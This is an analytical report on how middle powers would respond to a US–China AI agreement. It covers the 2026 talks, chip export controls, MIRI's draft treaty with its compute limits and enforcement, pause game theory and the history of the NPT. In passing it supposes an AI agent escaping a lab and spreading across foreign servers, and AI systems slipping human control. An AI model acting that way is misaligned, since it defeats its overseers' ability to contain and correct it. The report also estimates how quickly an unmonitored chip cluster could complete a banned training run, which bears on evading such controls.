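# How excluded middle powers would respond to a US–China agreement on AI

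## A US–China agreement on AI and the states outside it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence by a wide margin, and in 2026 their governments began talking about its dangers. The talks have so far produced a dialogue, a plan for an emergency channel and some spoken assurances. They could eventually lead the two countries to accept limits on the AI they build themselves, or to agree on limits for everybody. Any agreement between them on advanced AI (a compact, for short) would matter a good deal to the roughly 190 countries that had no part in writing it, and some of those countries have the money, engineers or factories to make a compact work or to spoil it. No compact that limits anyone exists as of 6 December 2026, so a forecast of how other countries would respond has to start from what the two powers might agree.

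### Models, chips and the rules on selling them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released one named Mythos, which had an unprecedented capacity for cyberattack. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that this capacity made officials in both Washington and Beijing more worried about AI. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The difference matters a great deal to a country that builds neither kind, because a government can order a company to cut off a foreign customer, but nobody can recall a model that the customer has already downloaded.

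Training and running these models takes processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. A United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries. The estimate covers only the biggest machines, but those are the ones that train frontier models.

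China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips or private capital. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money.

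The chip gap is partly due to export controls, government rules that ban the supply of a technology to foreigners or require a licence for it. In 2025 the US government required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. Some US rules also cover chipmaking equipment that companies build abroad with American technology, so a foreign firm may need American permission to sell a machine it made. In June 2026 an American directive against foreign users led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers until the government lifted the controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that week that the second-tier H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, according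 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The two powers hold about nine tenths of the large machines, but they also depend on other countries to build them. Several chokepoints in the AI supply chain lie outside both powers. A chokepoint is a step that few firms or countries can perform and others cannot quickly replace. According to Brookings, American industry gets lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

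### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The summit did lead to an agreement to hold a new round of official talks on AI safety, though Chow wrote in July that the governments had announced few details. Later that month, in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson cited an "important consensus" between the two leaders on AI but did not describe it.

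Each side had a fairly plain motive for talking. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese officials at first took Mythos for American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access. Later, she said, they began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is how Washington gets to see where Chinese AI is going. Neither motive requires much trust or gives the two governments a reason to invite anyone else. Feifei Hung, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, complained that Taiwan's security was becoming a subject of bilateral talks in which Taiwan had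 no seat.

The first written result came with President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents, which some people likened to the red telephone of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the White House did not define an incident in the text it published.

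According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent also said that future discussions could address protocols for autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The two countries would find it hard to handle the second subject alone, since hackers and terrorists can work from third countries. A Bessent speech covered in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, suggests that the channel was still being set up as of 11 November.

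Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the aggregator BigGo Finance, uses "minimum" instead of "joint" and is no more specific. The only specific detail came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

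The two governments have described these results in different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording from September. For November, the official Chinese text is the news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The nearest American equivalent is Bessent's interview.

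| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

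Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the one he prefers, "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council published its own version within a day and still used "AI". The difference is minor, but it is a reason to be cautious about one government's report of what the other has accepted.

The military point needs the same caution. Bessent described it in two ways in a single interview. In one version, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes; in the other, no major military operation starts without a human. An army could satisfy the second while leaving many smaller decisions to machines. In the Chinese account, Xi's sentence is about AI in general and does not single out weapons. The account does not mention guardrails, and it quotes Trump as calling for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super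 intelligence", which does not sound like arms control. Neither the account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session of the dialogue, though both governments had announced one for November.

The United States and China also disagree about whether AI governance should extend to other states. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump repeated this position in Shenzhen, rejecting global regulation of AI on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety.

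Chinese officials have taken two positions that are somewhat in tension. In September, a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for the world, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). Wang may have meant only that the two should prepare proposals for the UN. If he meant more, other countries would be receiving rules they had not helped write.

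The two presidents' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Three forms of compact

How much a compact would trouble other countries depends on whom it binds.

In a consultative compact, the two powers talk and warn each other, but neither gives up any capability. A third country loses little by being outside, except perhaps timely warnings. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and spread through servers in Brazil, China might hear of it from the United States before Brazil did.

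A mutual compact would limit the two powers themselves, for example by capping the size of training runs. It would not legally bind other countries, but it would still affect them, because most of the models they rent or download come from American and Chinese developers and would improve more slowly. A few governments might see a chance to catch up.

A general compact would impose the limits on everyone. The two powers would set the limits and could enforce them through the chips, cloud services and models that others need. Researchers outside government have already drafted a detailed agreement of this kind, but no government has adopted one.

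Only the consultative form exists, and it is incomplete because the parties have not defined "incident". The rule about humans in military decisions would be a first piece of a mutual compact if the two countries wrote it down and agreed on which decisions it covers. The American government rejects the idea of a general compact in public, and Wang's remark is about as close as a senior Chinese official has come to it.

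The general form is still worth taking seriously because two powers that limit themselves have to worry about anyone who does not. With a tenth of the large-scale compute, the rest of the world could not overtake them quickly, but limits that lasted for years would give a determined outsider time to catch up and give American and Chinese companies a motive to move their work abroad. The stricter the limits on the two powers, the more tempted they would be to extend them to others. But enforcing limits on everyone would mean inspecting or threatening allies and good customers, and each power would have to rely on the other to press its own partners. Washington and Beijing are still far from being able to rely on each other in this way, given that the US Commerce Department can tighten chip rules against China three days before a summit.

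### Middle powers and their four responses

A middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Japan, Germany, India and Brazil are middle powers, as are the richer Gulf states because of their money and energy. Pooling resources would help these states but would not close the gap. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and judges that no coalition of middle powers could approach that sum.

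These governments' priorities for AI differ somewhat from what the two superpowers are discussing. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Responding to a consultation takes a ministry little effort, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a government would fight for. But it does suggest that a compact restricting supply in the name of safety would affect what most governments say they care about most.

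A middle power that found itself under terms it had not set could respond in four ways:

- Resistance is open refusal of the rules, or an organised effort to change or replace them. India refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (the NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and binds all other parties not to acquire the weapons.
- Hedging means keeping ties to several suppliers, and the ability to build later, without breaking a rule now. Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led and the Chinese-led groupings on AI.
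- A covert programme is state work on a restricted technology that a government hides from the states enforcing the restriction. Iraq was a party to the NPT in the 1980s while it worked in secret on enriching uranium for a bomb.
- An access bargain is a deal in which a state accepts limits or alignment in return for supply of the technology. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions in 2025 to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

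A government can do more than one of these at once, and often will. It can bargain publicly for chips while keeping a domestic research team together in case the bargaining fails.

The effectiveness of each response depends on the form of the compact, and hedging is the clearest case. Hedging works because the United States and China compete as suppliers, so a country refused by one can turn to the other. A consultative compact leaves that competition intact. Under a general compact, both would withhold the same technology, and even a country that had spent years cultivating good relations with each would have no alternative supplier for it. Its remaining options would be to defy the rules, evade them or trade something for an exception.

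### Pax Silica and WAICO

For the present the two powers are competing for other countries' loyalty, and each has set up a club.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and semiconductors to data centres and models. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after these additions. Japan and South Korea had signed earlier, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

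Funding for Pax Silica is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million to build a platform that would speed chips, AI equipment and minerals through customs, with Panama's ports as the first trial. The group matters because its members include most of the places that control a chokepoint in chip production.

China's club is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2025, Xi took up the proposal at that year's APEC summit, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. That offer is aimed at the demand for capacity that governments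 expressed to the UN. It is hard to tell how much membership adds, because countries can already download Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier at very little cost without joining.

Whether a state may belong to both groups came into question on 14 August, when Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, whose contents Brookings describes. The letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement on growth, some of whom had never signed the Pax Silica declaration. It describes signing the declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and rules out combining it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This condition is clearly aimed at WAICO, and Kazakhstan is the obvious example of a state that would breach it.

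The draft is undated, Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment. It is therefore evidence only of what some American officials were considering in the summer of 2026. Kazakhstan had in any case been able to sign up with both sides. But Brookings points out that the letter never names China, which should worry even countries with no interest in WAICO. A joint computing project run by Europe, Japan and South Korea could count as a duplicative initiative as easily as an organisation in Shanghai, if an official in Washington decided that the project's expectations conflicted with American ones.

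## The fullest draft of a two-power agreement and its terms for other countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, has written a full draft of a general compact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and appendices on how to reach such an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is still the best guide to what a general compact would mean for other countries, because it covers details that summit statements leave out, such as who votes and who may buy chips.

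### Why the limits would apply to everyone

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its builders intend, and that losing control of one would plausibly lead to human extinction. They think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the proposed halt, which could last for decades.

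This danger does not depend on which country builds the system, so a halt by one or two countries would only delay it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the US and China both halted without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". Their proposal therefore starts with the two leaders and extends the same limits to all other countries.

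### The thresholds and the inspectors

An executive council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and its decisions need the consent of both. Below the council, a technical body runs the monitoring and proposes changes to the technical limits. Either member of the council can veto these changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the main limits immediately, but only for thirty days.

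The limits on training count FLOP, the arithmetic operations that go into a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer has to report the run in advance, open its code and data to review and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

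Models that already exist can stay in use, but nobody may retrain one with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The ban's compute limit is lower than what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because improving algorithms would allow steadily more capable models under a fixed limit. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

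Checking a FLOP count requires knowing where the chips are, so each signatory would have 120 days to place every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip used as the unit of measurement) in declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

### How long a forbidden run would take

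The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long an illegal run would take on different numbers of chips. The time is the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer uses. Scher and colleagues assume a low-precision number format called FP8 and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, or about 10^15 at 50% utilisation. A thousand H100s would therefore perform about 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about a million seconds.

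| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 days | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 731 days |

These times would roughly double in the more precise 16-bit format. In either format, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitored range in a week or two but would need years to reach the forbidden range.

For a government, the first row matters more. At the 2025 price, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million. Any middle power could afford that, so the price would not stop it from breaking the ban in under two weeks. It would also have to obtain the chips and keep them hidden, and the draft focuses on making both difficult. The draft also bans research into training methods that would link many small, scattered groups of chips.

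### The terms for a signatory

If South Korea signed the agreement as written, it could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. It could also send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, and attend a review conference every three years. Any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would take effect without South Korea's consent.

A Korean company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre, and either could refuse. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to the two governments, which is awkward for a company whose main competitors are American and Chinese. Any signatory could request an inspection of a suspected site, but both council members, the United States and China, would have to approve it.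 As the text stands, either of them could block an inspection on its own soil, but South Korea could not.

In return, signatories could own and run AI chips under supervision, and buy more with a presumption of approval. They could also keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, for example in medicine. But both council members would have to approve every transfer of machines for making AI chips. The council's members would pay the regular budget.

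Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. In a later post on countries that stay out, MIRI adds use of the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer members. None of the fifteen articles obliges anyone to provide these things, so a government that mainly wants to build AI capacity would give up a good deal with no guarantee of getting them in return.

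Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join the council, although MIRI describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers. A state that makes something the others need would have its best chance of joining before the two powers sign, because afterwards Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to admit it.

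### The terms for a non-party

Article I reserves potentially dangerous AI chips and chip factories for signatories and denies them to everyone else "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". It refers to Articles V and VII, which cover the declared sites and the monitoring inside them. A country outside the agreement would have no approved way to run a large cluster. Under Article VI, signatories would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to a non-party.

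Article VI also covers much more than AI. Signatories would need the technical body's authorisation to sell a non-party any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. If the two powers applied this rule strictly, a country that refused to sign could have trouble equipping its offices and telephone networks, and few governments would accept that to keep an AI programme.

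Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in signatory countries and use existing models online, but according to the commentary, the coalition could cut off access to both. A non-party would keep any open-weight models it had already downloaded, but it could not easily replace the chips that run them.

Article XII deals with a country that tries to build anyway. Signatories would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, any signatory with "credible evidence" could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other signatories would agree in advance not to retaliate.

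The draft sets a low threshold for these measures, because it counts unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The 12-day run on a thousand chips would qualify, although it would use only a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues defend pre-emptive action under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence against an armed attack, and cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents. Those cases show that powerful states sometimes act in this way, but they do not make a non-party likely to regard an attack on its data centre as lawful.

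### Joining late and leaving

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical route from today's talks to the full agreement. It starts with American and Chinese declarations, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Other countries might join early monitoring and later make voluntary disclosures, but the United States and China lead the negotiation of the binding limits. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles a step in the second of the route's six stages. A middle power that waited for a formal treaty conference might therefore find the main terms already settled.

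Leaving would be harder than joining. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked under Article XII if it tried to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The terms would make hedging almost impossible, since a signatory could not keep the means to build superintelligence later and a non-party could not legally acquire them.

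Most of the other provisions have some precedent in arms control, such as inspections of missile factories and limits on the size of warships. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent makes a mechanism look feasible but doesn't prove that it would work for AI. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher told listeners not to conclude that the treaty was "a super normal thing".

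### Would nearly all states join?

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers would attract nearly all other states, even if some were reluctant. They base this mostly on the two countries' influence and lead in AI. The prediction is quite plausible as a claim about how many countries would sign. Most countries have no company training models on the forbidden scale, so they would lose little by signing, and they could lose access to ordinary chips if they refused. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the nuclear treaty that the draft imitates.

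But the prediction assumes that other governments will come to see AI as similarly dangerous, or that the two powers will punish those that do not. MIRI itself gives several reasons why countries might stay out. Monitoring is expensive for a small economy, companies fear competitors that are not bound by the rules, and companies outside the coalition could make large profits by developing AI near the frontier. The countries with the strongest reasons to refuse would be those with laboratories, chips or cheap energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and North Korea left it, and all four are generally believed to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could likewise attract nearly every other country except the few able to build advanced AI.

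MIRI's better argument is that if the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips all took part, outsiders could not replace their hardware as it wore out or became obsolete. The agreement would then depend much more on the cooperation of a handful of suppliers than on 190 signatures. It would also depend on each of the two powers refusing sales to friendly countries year after year, and nothing in the draft guarantees that they would.

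### Would outsiders catch up in a couple of years?

Scher and colleagues estimate that a two-country halt would last a couple of years, citing a comparison of national AI progress by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is how long they expect the next competitor to take to reach the frontier at which the two powers had stopped. They add that nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

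Several things could shorten the period. Without global enforcement, outsiders could go on buying chips, and American and Chinese researchers could move abroad. Outsiders could also build on open-weight models instead of starting from nothing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching a fixed level of ability after two years would take a ninth of the original compute. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggested that this kind of catch-up progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 1/3,600 of the original compute after two years, and a well-funded outsider might need only months. The 60-fold figure comes from one tentative analysis, but the length of the period depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well.

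Outsiders have far less hardware and money than the two leaders, however, which would slow them down. The two powers could also slow them by withholding chips, though that would already be a form of global enforcement. Two years is a reasonable rough guess for a halt that leaves the chip trade open, and it is more likely too long than too short. The estimate is too uncertain to use as a planning date for a treaty.

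### Two designs with easier terms

Some proposals would control chips in the same way but prohibit less. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the United States and its allies. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly, roughly as nuclear inspectors check reactors. Only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Training would continue, and the restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

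Belfield's plan would need active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so several middle powers would become enforcers. Belfield concedes that other countries would resent a division based on who may have the technology, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely objectors. The plan is not an agreement between the two powers, since Belfield expects China to remain outside it. A country refused chips could still hedge by asking China for them, although the hardware would be worse.

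Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such an agreement should end. China and the NATO countries would sign a hypothetical agreement to cap training compute, while some less capable states would remain outside. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

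The notice period is short so that the signatories can leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building frontier AI. Finke has in mind a non-signatory that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all. A capable non-party therefore has some power over the agreement, since it could bring it down by starting construction, but the signatories would have strong reason to stop it. The time limit also makes waiting more attractive, because a government that would not give up frontier AI for decades might well do so for five years, keeping its engineers employed on permitted work in the meantime.

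### When a pause is in a state's interest

Sceptics of any halt argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), using a model in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each either race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which does harm C to both states.

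A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B, the boost from racing, is (1 − s) divided by σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. If the two states are equally capable, Q is 0.5. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.6. Each state will then keep a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

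A state must be much more afraid to pause while its rival races. A second formula in the model puts that threshold at about 8.9 for the same two states. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Below 1.6, both race. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8, so a pause is easier to sustain when losing is less humiliating.

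Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, which counters the claim that a pause is always irrational. They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. But the polls are American, and nobody can measure C directly. Their result cannot establish that a pause is rational now.

The model does not cover smaller states. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by the concentration of computing power and talent, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Their formulas suggest that a country far behind the leaders would find racing and pausing almost equally attractive, because its chance of winning is close to zero either way, and so both its expected prize and the danger it adds are tiny. Its choice would then depend on chip supplies, sanctions,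 national pride and the interests of domestic companies, which the model leaves out.

Such a country might still care a great deal about whether the leading AI powers race. On the forum LessWrong, eva b argues that most middle powers have an interest in preventing superintelligence anywhere, including in the United States and China. Under this proposal, which reverses MIRI's order of membership, middle powers would form the first coalition and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join.

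## How two superpowers made the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

MIRI modelled its draft partly on the NPT, the closest historical precedent for a general compact. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, wrote most of the treaty between 1965 and 1968, largely in private, and nearly every other government eventually joined. The treaty is less equal than MIRI's draft in one important way, because it let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. A forecast of how middle powers would respond to an AI agreement depends a good deal on why so many governments accepted that inequality and what they got in return.

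### Why the two rivals wanted a treaty

The first proposals for a non-proliferation agreement, in the late 1950s, came mainly from worry about American weapons in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* traces the idea to American transfers of nuclear weapons, actual and proposed, to West Germany and NATO. By the 1960s Washington was considering a "multilateral force" of nuclear weapons that NATO members would own jointly. Negotiations on a treaty began in 1965 but soon stalled over this plan, because Moscow thought it would give West Germany a route to the bomb.

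Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet Union, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet ministries and the KGB backed it with little argument, above all to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. In 1966 the foreign ministry warned the party leadership that ten countries could soon begin making nuclear weapons: India, Canada, Italy, Japan, Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands, Israel, Czechoslovakia and, most dangerously, West Germany. Six of the ten were American allies and one was a Soviet ally, and each superpower could put far more pressure on its own allies than on the other's.

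American forecasts were just as gloomy. Scheinman (2021) recalls that some forecasters of the 1960s thought the number of nuclear-armed countries might soon reach 20 to 25.

The foreign ministry in Moscow also expected China to cite the treaty as evidence of Soviet collusion with the United States, but it decided that the treaty was worth it.

### Two years of private drafting

In July 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American arms control agency, showed the Soviet negotiator Alexei Roshchin a short text "on a personal basis", so that either government could disown it. The text banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to any state without them. It did not mention transfers to a group of states, the issue the two sides were quarrelling about. If Roshchin asked about the gap, Fisher was to reply only that simple wording might avoid some difficulties. Roshchin noticed the gap and told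 Fisher that the text could not serve as a basis for negotiations.

The foreign ministers, Andrei Gromyko and Dean Rusk, met in New York that September and agreed on the principle that neither country would hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to a group of states. NATO could keep its existing arrangements, including joint nuclear planning. Rusk thought this amounted to 99% of an agreement.

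The remaining 1% took months to settle. A working group met in the hotel rooms of William Foster, the chief American negotiator. President Lyndon Johnson rejected its first wording, which named military alliances, because he would not risk breaking up NATO and wanted Rusk to consult the allies first. The final treaty bans transfers of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without naming one.

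In February 1967 the talks moved to a disarmament committee in Geneva with five Western, five communist and eight non-aligned members. The United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs. According to Timerbaev, the two delegations agreed on recommendations before presenting them to the committee. The committee worked by consensus, so the other members could in principle delay agreement, but they were usually reacting to a text the two superpowers had already settled. Japan and West Germany had more to give up than most of the members, but they could only send observers.

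Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that within days the two sides had a draft complete except for the clause on verification. They submitted it in Geneva on 24 August, still without that clause. The same day, the State Department sent its *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* to American embassies, which were to ask other governments for their support. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, and it opened for signature on 1 July. The talks continued even though the United States was fighting in Vietnam throughout.

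### What the treaty requires of each side

Articles I and II contain the basic exchange. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. The other parties promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them. The treaty's text, published by UNODA as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, does not define "manufacture". Foster told the US Senate that building a prototype would count, which left a state free to do much of the work leading up to one. The US government said publicly that even separating plutonium was compatible with peaceful use as long as inspectors could watch.

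Article III sets up those inspections, known as safeguards. A non-nuclear party must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. For the first members, talks with the agency had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and produce a working agreement within 18 months. The article does not require any inspections in the nuclear-weapon states.

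This was the hardest article to agree on, partly because several Western European countries already had their own inspectorate, Euratom. According to a State Department history, the Americans insisted in August 1967 that Euratom survive and that there be a transition period. The final text lets states make their agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States".

Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear state unless the resulting material is under safeguards. A country that refused to join could therefore still buy if it accepted inspections of what it bought. MIRI's draft is much harsher, since its signatories would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties at all.

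Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In practice, suppliers decided how far this right extended. The United States and its European allies soon restricted gas centrifuge technology, which is used to enrich uranium. The United States confirmed Japan's right to reprocess plutonium in 1988, while Iran, which claims the same kind of right, had to accept tight limits in 2015. Suppliers could similarly limit any AI access that a future compact promises to have-nots.

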